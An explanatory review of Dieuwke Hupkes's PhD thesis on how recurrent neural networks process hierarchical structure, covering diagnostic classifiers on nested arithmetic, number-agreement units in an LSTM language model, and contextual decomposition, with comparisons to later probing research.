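# Dieuwke Hupkes's PhD thesis on hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language

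## What does the thesis ask, and what must a reader know to follow it?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step. Until about 2015, such networks interested mainly cognitive scientists, partly because people also take in a sentence word by word. But sentences have a hierarchical structure, in which phrases sit inside other phrases, and their meaning depends on how the words are grouped. In *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Dieuwke Hupkes (2020) asked whether recurrent networks can process this structure, and how researchers can find out how they do it. She defended the thesis, supervised by Willem Zuidema and Rens Bod, at the University of Amsterdam on 17 June 2020.

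Both questions stem from a larger one about whether a trained network can help explain how people process language. Hupkes gives a qualified yes. In the abstract she writes of a "positive picture" of recurrent networks as explanatory models, and in the last chapter she calls them "perhaps not perfect, but definitely adequate models of natural language".

The project began in 2015 with a different aim. Hupkes planned to build a neurally plausible semantic parser, a program that works out what a sentence means by methods a brain might conceivably use. She would first study why existing models of sentence structure worked. Most of these were symbolic, meaning they used explicit rules and categories. She would then build models that gradually dropped symbolic assumptions, such as discrete grammatical categories and tree structures supplied in advance.

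She soon abandoned this plan because she could not adjust or understand a neural network as she could a symbolic model, which made it hard to build knowledge of grammar into the network. Meanwhile, neural networks improved without that knowledge, through larger data sets, better training algorithms and new designs. Hupkes admits that she sometimes finds this disappointing, but it gave her something new to study. In the early days of connectionism, the school that models the mind with networks of simple units, researchers typically trained their networks on fewer than 100 sentences. Newer networks had learned from large bodies of ordinary text and captured many of the phenomena that interest linguists. Studying them suited her motives. After the defence, Proff (2020) reported in *Lightening up the black box* that Hupkes had wondered since childhood how brains process language and had little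 interest in building the best-performing network.

### What would make a network an explanatory model?

Hupkes sets three prerequisites. Architectural similarity means that the model shares some relevant aspects of processing with people. Behavioural similarity means that it reproduces or approximates what people do with the phenomenon under study, here nested structure. Interpretability means that researchers can gain insight into how the model does this. Which aspects of processing are relevant depends on the question. A model without friction may help someone understand gravity, but it can't be used to calculate the terminal velocity of an object falling from a tall building.

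When Hupkes started, many linguists saw no reason to give up symbolic models, which are easy to interpret, for "black-box" networks. People with a background in neuroscience thought artificial networks were too different from real brains to be informative about humans. Hupkes grants much of this, and she too preferred symbolic models as explanations. But she replies to the linguists that the brain has no obvious means of representing rules or symbols, so even a symbolic model that described language perfectly would leave open how a brain could implement it. She replies to the neuroscientists that the networks resemble people in some respects that matter. They too have no explicit means of representing rules, and the recurrent ones must process their input in order, bit by bit, in time proportional to its length.

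Many devices that nobody would take for a model of the mind also satisfy this short list. Hupkes presents the similarity as her conviction and does not test it. Her experiments concern behaviour and interpretability. She judges even behaviour mostly against the correct answer in arithmetic or English grammar, and leaves direct comparison with human subjects to future work.

Matching behaviour would not be enough in any case, and recent work shows why interpretability belongs on the list. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three language models (networks that learn to predict words from their context) of similar size. They tested how well the models' probabilities tracked people's guesses of the missing word, usually the last, in about 3,000 sentences. In their final layers, two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, gave nearly the same probabilities,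 with a correlation of 0.92. But across successive layers, Pythia's predictions built up gradually, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. If two models agree in their output but differ in how they arrive at it, we cannot tell from their fit to human data which of them, if either, works as people do.

Some psycholinguists draw a sceptical conclusion from this gap. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading every text ever written, and asks why the mechanisms in their heads should correspond to ours. In their reply to him and other critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that such aliens would be worth studying even if the mechanisms differed. They say dolphin scientists could learn a lot about catching prey from sharks, which find it by sensing electric fields instead of by echo. On this view, language models are "model systems"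 that supply hypotheses about the brain.

Hupkes reaches much the same conclusion. She finds that recurrent networks meet all three prerequisites, and proposes using them to generate hypotheses that psycholinguistic experiments and brain recordings can then test. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) places explanations on a scale from how language could possibly work to how it actually works. The thesis belongs near the "possibly" end, because a network that handles nested phrases without built-in rules proves that such a system can exist, but leaves open whether the brain is one.

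### Nested structure in a sentence and a sum

Hierarchical compositionality means that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and on the nested way in which they combine. In the sentence "The boy near the cars greets the farmer", the words "near the cars" belong with "the boy", and together they form the subject. So the boy does the greeting, and the verb is singular even though the noun right before it is plural. Someone who paid attention only to neighbouring words would think the cars did the greeting and expect a plural verb.

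The same thing is clearer in arithmetic. The expression ( ten minus ( five plus three ) ) equals two, but ( ( ten minus five ) plus three ) equals eight. The numbers and operators are in the same order in both, so only the grouping changes the answer.

Arithmetic is also useful for experiments because every expression has exactly one right value, and the researcher knows all the rules that produced it. With English, a network may get the right answer through a shortcut that ignores structure, and researchers can't be sure they have ruled out every such shortcut. Failures are also hard to interpret, since they may reflect only the particular network being tested. Hupkes therefore starts with artificial languages and turns to English afterwards.

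### How a recurrent network works

The network first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. At step t it combines the vector for the current word, xₜ, with its own previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁. The hidden state is the vector of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next and from which it computes its output. In the simplest version, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, the update is

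hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here W and U are tables of weights and b is a constant. The network learns all three in training and uses the same values at every step. The function tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. By the time the network reaches the tenth word, anything it retains of the first has passed through this update nine times.

Information can in principle survive all these steps, but simple recurrent networks often fail to learn connections between distant words. Training works backwards from an error at the output to the weights that contributed to it, and the correcting signal fades quickly as it passes back through the steps.

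Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get around this. It adds a second vector, the memory cell c, and three gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current word and the previous hidden state. Two of the gates govern the memory cell:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication of two vectors, and c̃ₜ is the candidate, the new content that could be stored. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, so, despite its name, a value of 1 keeps everything. The input gate i sets how much of the candidate is added.

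Suppose one unit of the cell holds the value 0.9. With f = 1 and i = 0 it still holds 0.9 after the next word, and after ten more words if the gates stay as they are. With f = 0 and i = 1 the candidate replaces the old value completely. The output gate o then decides how much of the cell shows in the hidden state:

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

A unit can therefore hold information through a long stretch of text without affecting the output, then release it when the output gate opens. This is well suited to a language with long-distance connections, although the design doesn't force a network to use its gates that way.

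A few more terms recur in the thesis:

- The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate memory cell.
- An encoder-decoder processes a whole input first and then produces an output from the result, as in translation.
- The recurrent language models in the thesis instead make a prediction at every step: a probability for each word in the vocabulary to come next.
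- Attention is an extra component that gives a decoder access to all the encoder's states, weighted by their relevance to the output it is about to produce.

### Why recurrent networks and not Transformers?

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is a network built on attention alone, with no recurrence. By the time Hupkes finished her thesis, Transformers outperformed recurrent networks in most applications, and she sometimes had to defend her choice to study recurrent ones. One reason she gives is that Transformers did not exist when she began. Her main reason is that recurrent networks process a sequence word by word, while Transformers take in the words together and relate them to one another directly. She cites the opening of Elman's 1990 article, "Time is clearly important in cognition", and argues that networks based only on attention lose this element of time. In her view, we may learn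 about the static structure of language from Transformers, but they cannot directly show how a person processes a sentence as it arrives.

In a footnote in her last chapter, Hupkes concedes that GPT-2 may be an exception, because as a language model it also receives its input incrementally. This weakens her argument, especially now that most large language models in general use follow the same design.

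Recurrent networks and Transformers still differ in memory. A recurrent network must compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size, while a Transformer can access every earlier word in its context. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this access as lossless and contrast it with humans' limited memory. They added various memory limits to Transformers' attention and compared the results with how long people take to read each word. Limits that depended on the content of the intervening words fit the reading times best. This supports Hupkes's instinct that human-like constraints matter, and shows that researchers can add them to a Transformer.

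*If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) reports that how widely a Transformer spreads its attention over earlier words helps predict human reading times, even after accounting for how predictable each word is. The spread may reflect something like the effort of retrieving an item from memory.

In direct comparisons, neither design clearly predicts human responses better. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) reviews earlier studies of the N400, a brain response that tends to be larger for unexpected words. Almost all of them found that Transformers predicted its size better than recurrent networks did, but results for reading times were mixed. The paper also reports that newer recurrent designs match Transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension. Hupkes's argument from time is therefore a fair reason to study recurrent networks, but not a good reason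 to disregard Transformers.

### The plan of the thesis, and who did the work

The thesis has three parts. The first uses two artificial languages. Hupkes uses nested arithmetic to introduce a method for testing what information a network's internal states contain, and a language of operations on strings of letters to separate several senses of "compositional". The second part examines how one English LSTM language model matches verbs to distant subjects. The third tests whether extra guidance during training changes the kind of solution a network finds.

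Most of the chapters are based on joint papers, and Hupkes states in footnotes who contributed what. The arithmetic language comes from Sara Veldhoen's master's thesis, and Veldhoen wrote the underlying paper with Hupkes and Zuidema. Verna Dankers and Mathijs Mul ran the experiments on the string language, while Hupkes and Elia Bruni supervised. Hupkes and Zuidema designed the experiments for the first of the three chapters on English, and the master's students Mario Giulianelli, Jack Harding and Florian Mohnert carried them out.

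Hupkes contributed less to the next chapter, an ablation study in which the researchers switched off single units of the network to see what it could no longer do. Yair Lakretz led the study and did many of the analyses. Hupkes ran several of the experiments and helped write the paper, and she reports the study mostly in the third person to avoid claiming its ideas as her own. The last chapter on English, which traces how much each input word contributes to a prediction, developed from Jaap Jumelet's master's thesis, and applying the technique to language models was his idea. The work on guided training began with Anand Kumar Singh's master's thesis, and a group of students under Hupkes and Bruni then analysed the resulting networks.

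## How do recurrent networks work out nested arithmetic?

Hupkes's first experiment uses an artificial language of arithmetic expressions. Its 25 words are the numerals from minus ten to ten, "plus", "minus" and the two brackets. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so each expression has only one structure. That structure matters because the language includes subtraction. If it had only "plus", a network could get the right answer without using the brackets, by adding the numbers in order.

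### Can the networks learn the language?

Hupkes trained 20 simple recurrent networks (SRNs, the basic design that Elman introduced), 20 GRUs and 20 LSTMs. All were tiny, with a hidden state of 15 numbers and a vector of two numbers for each word. Each network trained on a random sample of 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numerals). It read an expression word by word, and a linear output layer computed an answer from the last hidden state. Training reduced the squared difference between this answer and the correct one. The network got no other feedback, so it had to learn the role of the brackets from this error alone.

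The test expressions had up to nine numerals, or 33 words including operators and brackets. The training data had no expressions with three, six, eight or nine numerals. The errors of the GRUs and LSTMs grew slowly with length but didn't jump at these new lengths. One would expect a jump if the networks had learned a separate method for each length in training.

The SRNs did much worse. Three of the 20 failed even on expressions with three numerals, and the best still had a far larger error than the average GRU or LSTM. Hupkes could not tell what, if anything, the SRNs had learned about structure, and analysed only the gated networks further.

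### Two strategies for solving a sum from left to right

A low error does not show how a network reaches its answers. Hupkes described two procedures that a network reading one word at a time could use. An example input is ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), which equals −1.

Under the recursive strategy, the network finishes each bracket before using its result. It stores the 5 and the minus sign, works out 2 − 3 = −1, and adds 7 to get 6. It then returns to the 5 and computes 5 − 6 = −1. This requires a stack, a store in which the last item in is the first out, to hold the unfinished results and the operators that will later connect them.

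Under the cumulative strategy, the network keeps a running total for the whole expression and updates it at every number. It starts with 5. The 2 falls under a minus sign, so the total drops to 3. The 3 falls under two minus signs, which cancel, so the total rises to 6. Then the inner bracket closes and only the first minus still applies, so the 7 is subtracted and the total becomes −1. The network also has to track what Hupkes calls the mode, which is whether to add or subtract the next number. It needs a stack to store earlier modes but doesn't need one for numbers.

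| Next words | Recursive: result in current bracket | Recursive: number set aside | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( 5 | 5 | none | 5 | add |
| − ( ( | 0 | 5 | 5 | subtract |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | subtract |
| − | 2 | 5 | 3 | add |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 6 | add |
| ) | −1 | 5 | 6 | subtract |
| + 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 | subtract |
| ) ) | −1 | none | −1 | add |

(The recursive procedure also stores a zero whenever a bracket opens before any number. The table leaves these out.)

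Both strategies give the right answer, so correct answers alone can't show which one a network uses. But the strategies require it to keep different information in memory along the way. After the word "three", a network using the recursive strategy should hold −1, and one using the cumulative strategy should hold 6.

### From single units to diagnostic classifiers

Researchers can investigate what a network holds in memory by plotting the activation of each hidden unit, meaning each number in the hidden state, while the network reads. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues did this in 2015 with a network that predicted text character by character, and found a unit that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks. Hupkes tried the same with her best GRU. Two of its 15 units changed sharply whenever the mode switched. A third seemed to follow the scope of a minus, the part of the expression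 it applies to. But one of the two "mode" units hardly affected the output, and she could not tell from the plots whether the network computed the mode.

She also saw more general problems with plots. They give impressions instead of measurements, and nobody can inspect them for thousands of expressions. They miss information that a network spreads over several units, and they mislead when one unit serves several functions. These problems get worse as networks grow.

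The method she used instead first appeared in a workshop paper. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, reasoned that if a network computes or keeps track of some variable, it should be possible to extract that variable from its hidden states. A diagnostic classifier is a simple model that researchers train to do this. For the arithmetic language, the method has four steps:

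1. State a hypothesis about what the network computes, for example that it keeps a running total.
2. Derive the value that the variable should have after each word. In the example above, the running total after the four numerals is 5, 3, 6 and −1.
3. Run the trained network on many expressions, with its weights frozen, and record the hidden state after each word. Then train a linear model to predict the value from the hidden state: v̂ₜ = w · hₜ + b. Here w contains 15 weights, one for each hidden unit, and b is a constant.
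4. Do the same for the rival hypothesis, and compare how well the two sets of predictions match their targets.

The classifier is linear so that it only reads out what is already in the hidden state. A more powerful classifier might compute the running total itself from traces of the words, and we would then learn little about the network from its success.

### Which strategy fits better?

The cumulative strategy fits much better than the recursive one. In 5,000 expressions with nine numerals, the values decoded from a trained GRU had a correlation with their targets of 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the recursive results. The classifiers also decoded the mode with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 for expressions of up to five numerals, and 0.93 for nine.

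The recursive and running-total strategies have some values in common, such as the first number and the final answer, so a classifier could partly predict the recursive results even from a network that kept only a running total. The correlation of 0.52 therefore doesn't mean that the network was half recursive. Hupkes concludes that the network is unlikely to use a fully recursive strategy with a stack of numbers, and the gap between the two correlations is wide enough to support her conclusion.

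It is less clear that the network follows the cumulative strategy as she described it. Under that strategy, the running total changes only at numbers, not at brackets or operators. The total decoded from the network changed a little with every word, which suggests that the network takes in information more gradually. How well the strategy fit also depended heavily on the shape of the expression.

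### The trouble with right-branching expressions

The classifiers for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching expressions, where the nesting is on the left, as in ( ( ( ( 3 − 1 ) − −5 ) − 4 ) − 2 ). They did poorly on right-branching expressions, where the nesting is on the right, as in ( 3 + ( 4 − ( 5 + ( 1 + −3 ) ) ) ).

Left-branching expressions were easier for the networks, although the written procedure implies that they should be harder because they depend more on the stack. Under that procedure, the network stores the current mode on the stack at every opening bracket and retrieves it at the matching closing bracket. In the left-branching example, brackets close between the numbers, so the network must keep retrieving modes before it can go on. In the right-branching example, all the brackets close at the end, when the total is already final, so the retrieved modes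 no longer matter.

The researchers later changed their interpretation of this result. Veldhoen and colleagues, who still called the strategy "incremental", found it unsurprising because a network can process left-branching expressions using only local information. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) called it inconsistent with the strategy and did not explain the mismatch in the longer journal version, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They also reported that the GRU's own answers were much worse for right-branching expressions. That probably accounts for some of the poor fit, because a classifier can't read an accurate total from a network that hasn't computed one.

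Hupkes proposes a refinement that makes sense of both readings. In the left-branching example, every mode that the procedure stores is "add", so the network has nothing to remember and can go back to adding whenever a bracket closes. It needs a stack only when a bracket opens after a minus. In the right-branching example, the minus before ( 5 + ... applies to everything up to the matching bracket, so the network has to subtract the 5, the 1 and the −3 while remembering that it is still within the scope of that minus.

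If the refinement is right, the hidden state should also encode whether the current word is within the scope of at least one minus, and how many brackets still have to close before that scope ends. Diagnostic classifiers could predict the first accurately for nearly all the gated networks, and they made very few errors on the second. Other classifiers could detect the scope of a minus inside the scope of another. In her last chapter, Hupkes calls the solution a "cumulative shortcut", in which the networks count embedded minus signs.

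The evidence for this refinement is weaker than the evidence against the recursive strategy. Hupkes devised the refinement after seeing the misfit, and she doesn't report a direct comparison with the original version, in which the network stores every mode. A network that tracked the mode in some other way might also carry information about scope.

Hupkes also investigated where the network stores information about minus scope. The classifier for minus scope gave large weights to several hidden units, suggesting that the information was spread among them. She then kept one weight at a time and set the rest to zero. In both the best GRU and the best LSTM, a single unit predicted the scope almost perfectly on its own, so large classifier weights do not reliably show where a network stores information. In the GRU's gates, no single value predicted the scope well. Hupkes finds this plausible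 because each gate value controls only one hidden unit, so many gates need the information at once.

### How much can a diagnostic classifier establish?

Hupkes tested a handful of hand-written strategies on networks with 15 hidden units and a vocabulary of 25 words. The networks may use a procedure that nobody wrote down and that only resembles the cumulative one. In her lecture slides *Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Hupkes (2019) writes that with diagnostic classification "we can narrow down" which strategy the networks follow. That describes the result better than the chapter's stronger statement that the classifiers "confirm" the refined hypothesis.

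At the end of the thesis, Hupkes values the method because it is simple, needs little computation and applies to any kind of neural network. In her view, its main weakness is that it can only test hypotheses the researcher already has, so it doesn't suit open-ended exploration. It also works badly when a network stores information in a form that a linear model can't decode. A more complex classifier may find the information, but then it is hard to know whether the network represented it or the classifier computed it. Hupkes recommends comparing rival hypotheses, as she did with the two strategies, instead of relying on a single accuracy score. The method doesn't show whether a network uses the information a classifier decodes, which she later tested on a language model.

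*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several further safeguards that other researchers have since developed. One is to train the same classifier on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorising. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Linear classifiers tend to pass this test, which supports Hupkes's choice of one. Another safeguard is to apply the classifier to a network with random weights, because even such networks can contain a surprising amount of decodable information. The arithmetic chapter has no such comparison, so we don't know how much of the 0.95 depends on what the GRU learned.

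### From a workshop paper to large language models

Several groups arrived at similar methods at about the same time. According to Belinkov, the first studies of this kind date from 2015 and looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) extended the approach to vectors for whole sentences. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and "probe" is now the usual name. Unlike most of the others, Veldhoen and colleagues derived a value to predict for every step of a procedure, so they could compare whole strategies instead of checking for one property at a time.

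Probes have since become routine tools, and some of their uses have little to do with explaining how a network works. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed such probes in its Gemini models. They need very little extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

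Researchers still use probes to study arithmetic with brackets. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B, a Transformer with about three billion weights, expressions with three numbers, such as 2 * ( 3 + 4 ). They could decode the intermediate result, here 7, from the model's activations. This looks more like Hupkes's recursive strategy than her cumulative one. But they did not test for a running total, the alternative, and they analysed only the 4,401 of 8,547 expressions that the model answered correctly.

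Testing a rival hypothesis matters because related quantities are easy to confuse. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models with six to eight billion weights. They probed several layers for quantities such as digits and carries, and could decode the quantity in 89% of 1,620 cases. They then added stricter tests, one of which checked whether the geometric pattern a probe found belonged to the quantity in question or to a related one. In 81% of the 1,330 cases that reached this test, it came from a related quantity. Only 46 cases passed every test, although Kumar and colleagues consider this count conservative. In their running example, 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit of the answer can succeed by reading off the 21.

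## How does a language model match a verb to a distant subject?

An English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as "greets" does with "the boy" in the earlier example "The boy near the cars greets the farmer". In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg turned this rule into a test for neural networks, called the number agreement task. A language model reads the sentence up to the verb, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to "greets" and "greet". The model is right if it gives the correct form the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

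Linzen and his co-authors used subject-verb agreement as a test of hierarchy because any number of words can stand between a subject and its verb. These may include attractors, which are nouns whose number differs from the subject's, such as "cars" when the subject is singular. They may even include other subjects with their own verbs. Picking the right noun every time therefore requires some analysis of the sentence's structure.

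In many sentences, though, a shortcut works just as well. The rule "use the first noun" gives the right answer for "The boy near the cars". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) note in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* that other researchers had attributed part of the networks' success to such shortcuts. A high score therefore doesn't show how a network finds the subject. Hupkes devotes three chapters to looking inside one network to find out.

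That network is an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units each, which Kristina Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text and published in 2018. Linzen's language models had done badly on the task, and he had concluded that training a model to predict words was not enough for it to learn the rule. Gulordava's network did much better. It even handled nonsense sentences, where meaning is no help because random words of the same grammatical type replace the content words.

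When Hupkes and her students repeated the test, the network got 78.0% of 41 ordinary sentences and 70.7% of 369 nonsense sentences right. The published figures were 81.0% and 74.1%, and Hupkes could not explain the differences. Neither published figure corresponds to a whole number of sentences, so both may be averages over several networks.

### Where does the network keep the subject's number?

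In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used diagnostic classifiers, the simple models that Hupkes had used to decode running totals in arithmetic, to look for the subject's number (singular or plural). They trained ten classifiers, one each for the hidden state, memory cell and three gates in each of the two layers. They then tested them separately on sentences where the network chose the right verb and those where it chose the wrong one.

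The classifier's average accuracy on the second layer's hidden state was 0.90 for sentences the network got right and 0.62 for those it got wrong. For the first layer, the figures were 0.74 and 0.57. So the network keeps grammatical number mainly in its second layer, and the number is hard to recover from that layer when the network makes a mistake. Each test set had only 50 to 100 sentences.

Giulianelli and colleagues also asked whether the network stores number in the same form all the way to the verb. They trained a separate classifier for each position in the sentence and tested each one at every other position. The verb always came six words after the subject, with the attractor halfway between them. Classifiers trained at the subject or the verb did poorly elsewhere, while those trained on the words in between worked well at one another's positions. The network seems to encode number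 in one form as it reads the subject, then keep it in a different, more stable form.

In the sentences the network got wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor appeared. After the attractor, it fell below chance. Hupkes concludes that much of the problem starts with how the network encodes the subject, and the attractor then makes it worse.

### Does the network use what a classifier finds?

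A classifier may decode information that has no effect on the network's output. The random-label tests mentioned earlier, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 as "control tasks", cannot rule this out. Hupkes points out that they show only what a classifier could have learned on its own.

The gap between 0.90 and 0.62 is some evidence that the network does use the number it stores. For a more direct test, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened in the network while it was reading:

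1. They let the network read as far as the subject and paused it.
2. They used a trained classifier to predict the verb's number from the hidden state h, and computed the error E between this prediction and the correct answer.
3. They moved the hidden state a little in the direction that reduces the error: h′ = h − 0.5 · ∂E/∂h. They did the same with the memory cell, in both layers.
4. They let the network read on from the changed state.

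Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.4% on the ordinary sentences (from 32 correct to 35) and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones (from 261 to 279). A gain of three sentences is weak evidence. The gain of 18 is more convincing, but the 369 nonsense sentences are not independent tests, because they are nine variants of each ordinary sentence.

The change also lasted. At later words, classifiers could decode the number more accurately, even from the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly. For example, in a sentence beginning "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests" before the intervention. Afterwards, the probability of "suggests" was almost the same, but that of "suggest" had dropped sharply.

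The method requires the correct answer in advance, so it can't be used to repair a language model. It is useful as a test of cause and effect, and it shows that the activations the classifier uses can change the choice of verb. It is weaker evidence of what the network does without intervention, because the researchers supplied information that the network may have lacked. Experiments that remove information are a useful complement to this test.

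### Two units that carry number over a distance

Lakretz and colleagues did this by ablation, setting each of the network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeating the agreement task. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence type and grammatical number instead of relying on sentences from Wikipedia. Two units stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "little change" means a drop of less than 10%.

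| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | little change | little change |
| The boys greet | 100 | little change | little change |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | little change | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | little change |

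Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Without the relevant unit, the network does little better than chance when there is an attractor. The network needs neither unit when the verb directly follows the subject. Lakretz and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained from other random starting points.

(Hupkes's chapter sometimes misprints the unit numbers as 766 and 998. It also seems to swap two results for the Wikipedia sentences: the intact network scored 93.9%, and removing unit 776 cut this to 75.3%.)

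The gates show how the units work. In "The boy near the cars greets", unit 988 goes through three stages:

- **Store.** At "boy", the forget gate is near 0 and the input gate near 1, so the memory cell drops its old content and takes in the new number.
- **Hold.** During "near the cars", the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate near 0. The cell keeps its value, and "cars" cannot overwrite it.
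- **Release.** Just before the verb, the output gate opens. The stored value reaches the output layer and raises the probability of singular verbs.

Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. In both units, the input gate fully closes one word later than it should under this scheme. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number.

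The network also has a cruder way of tracking number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on all the other units, and it could decode the subject's number for a few words but switched to the second noun's number when that noun appeared. They identified ten units that track number over this short range. Removing them hurt accuracy on the easy sentences, which explains why the network can handle those sentences without units 776 and 988.

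Hupkes compared the two long-distance units in sentences that the network got right and wrong, and the results complicate the earlier conclusion about where errors begin. In the generated sentences, there was almost no difference, and the units held the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb. Interference from the short-range units probably caused these errors, although nobody tested this directly. In the more varied Wikipedia sentences, the long-distance units themselves behaved differently when the network failed. So a poor encoding of the subject is only one of at least two possible causes of error.

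### What tells the gates when to open?

The gates must respond to where the subject's phrase ends and its verb begins in order to hold the subject's number for the right length of time. Lakretz and colleagues therefore looked for units that track sentence structure. They measured depth as how many phrases were still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth climbs to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". Depth usually grows with position in a sentence, so they chose examples to remove that correlation. A linear model using the hidden state could still explain about 85% of the variation in depth (R² = 0.85).

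Among the units with the largest weights in this model, unit 1150 has the clearest pattern. Its activity stays high from the subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and then drops. It also has unusually strong connections to the two number units. While active, it pushes their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, as the hold stage requires.

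Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial shortcuts cannot fully explain the network's success, and that it has to some extent learned to use structure. The evidence for unit 1150's role is good but indirect. Removing all the syntax units together significantly lowered accuracy on most of the sentence types with an intervening noun. But when they removed each of the 1,300 units individually, removing 1150 did not lower accuracy nearly as much as removing 776 or 988, probably because other units partly serve the same function.

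The generated sentences also can't rule out the first-noun rule by themselves, because the subject is always the first noun. A better argument against the rule is that unit 1150 responds to the right verb, not just the next one.

### Singular is the default

The network treats singular and plural differently, and Hupkes's last chapter on English helps explain why. She and Jaap Jumelet traced how much each word contributes to the choice of verb by adapting contextual decomposition, a method James Murdoch and colleagues published in 2018. It splits every activation into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that comes from everything else, then carries both parts through each step of the LSTM to the output.

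Splitting a sum is easy. The difficulty comes with functions such as tanh, where the effect of one part depends on the other. Here the method borrows Shapley values from game theory, which average the difference a part makes over every order in which the parts could be added. With a word's part β and the rest γ, the word's share of tanh(β + γ) is

½ [ tanh(β) + tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ) ]

Another question is which word to credit for a product, for example when a memory cell holds the subject's number and a later word opens the gate. The original method didn't count this as a contribution of the subject. Hupkes and Jumelet's version, generalised contextual decomposition, counts it by default but lets the researcher choose.

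They also changed how the method treats bias terms, the constants a network adds regardless of its input. The original method always added the bias first, which exaggerated its share. If a word, its context and the bias each contribute 0.4 inside a tanh, they should get equal shares of 0.28. Adding the bias first gives it 0.38 and the other two 0.23 each.

Hupkes and Jumelet then filtered out parts of the information and measured accuracy again. The table shows the percentage accuracy for sentences like "The boy near the cars greets".

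| Subject and second noun | All information | Only from the subject | Only from bias terms and initial state | Without the bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

Without information from any word, the network almost always chooses a singular verb, so it needs evidence of a plural subject to choose a plural one. This default comes largely from the bias terms inside the LSTM. The output layer's bias favors plural verbs, probably because in English they look the same as infinitives and are therefore more frequent. The two biases partly cancel out.

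The exact contributions deserve some caution. The method approximates Shapley values because computing them in full would take too long, and the words' contributions no longer add up to the total. The results also depend on which interactions the researcher counts. But Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) also found a singular default using a different method. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, they examined 20 LSTMs trained on Italian. When they removed the few most important units, every network tended to choose singular verbs even for plural subjects.

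### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

If so few units carry number over a distance, the network should have trouble when it has to store the number of two subjects at once. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the number units are holding the plural of "keys" for "are", so they have no room for the singular of "man", which "holds" must agree with. Hupkes predicted in a footnote that the network would fail on some sentences of this kind.

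The Italian study confirmed this. When the two subjects differed in number, the network whose errors Lakretz and colleagues analysed in detail did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. It did much better on the outer verb, although that verb is further from its subject. It made almost no errors when the first subject's verb came before the second subject.

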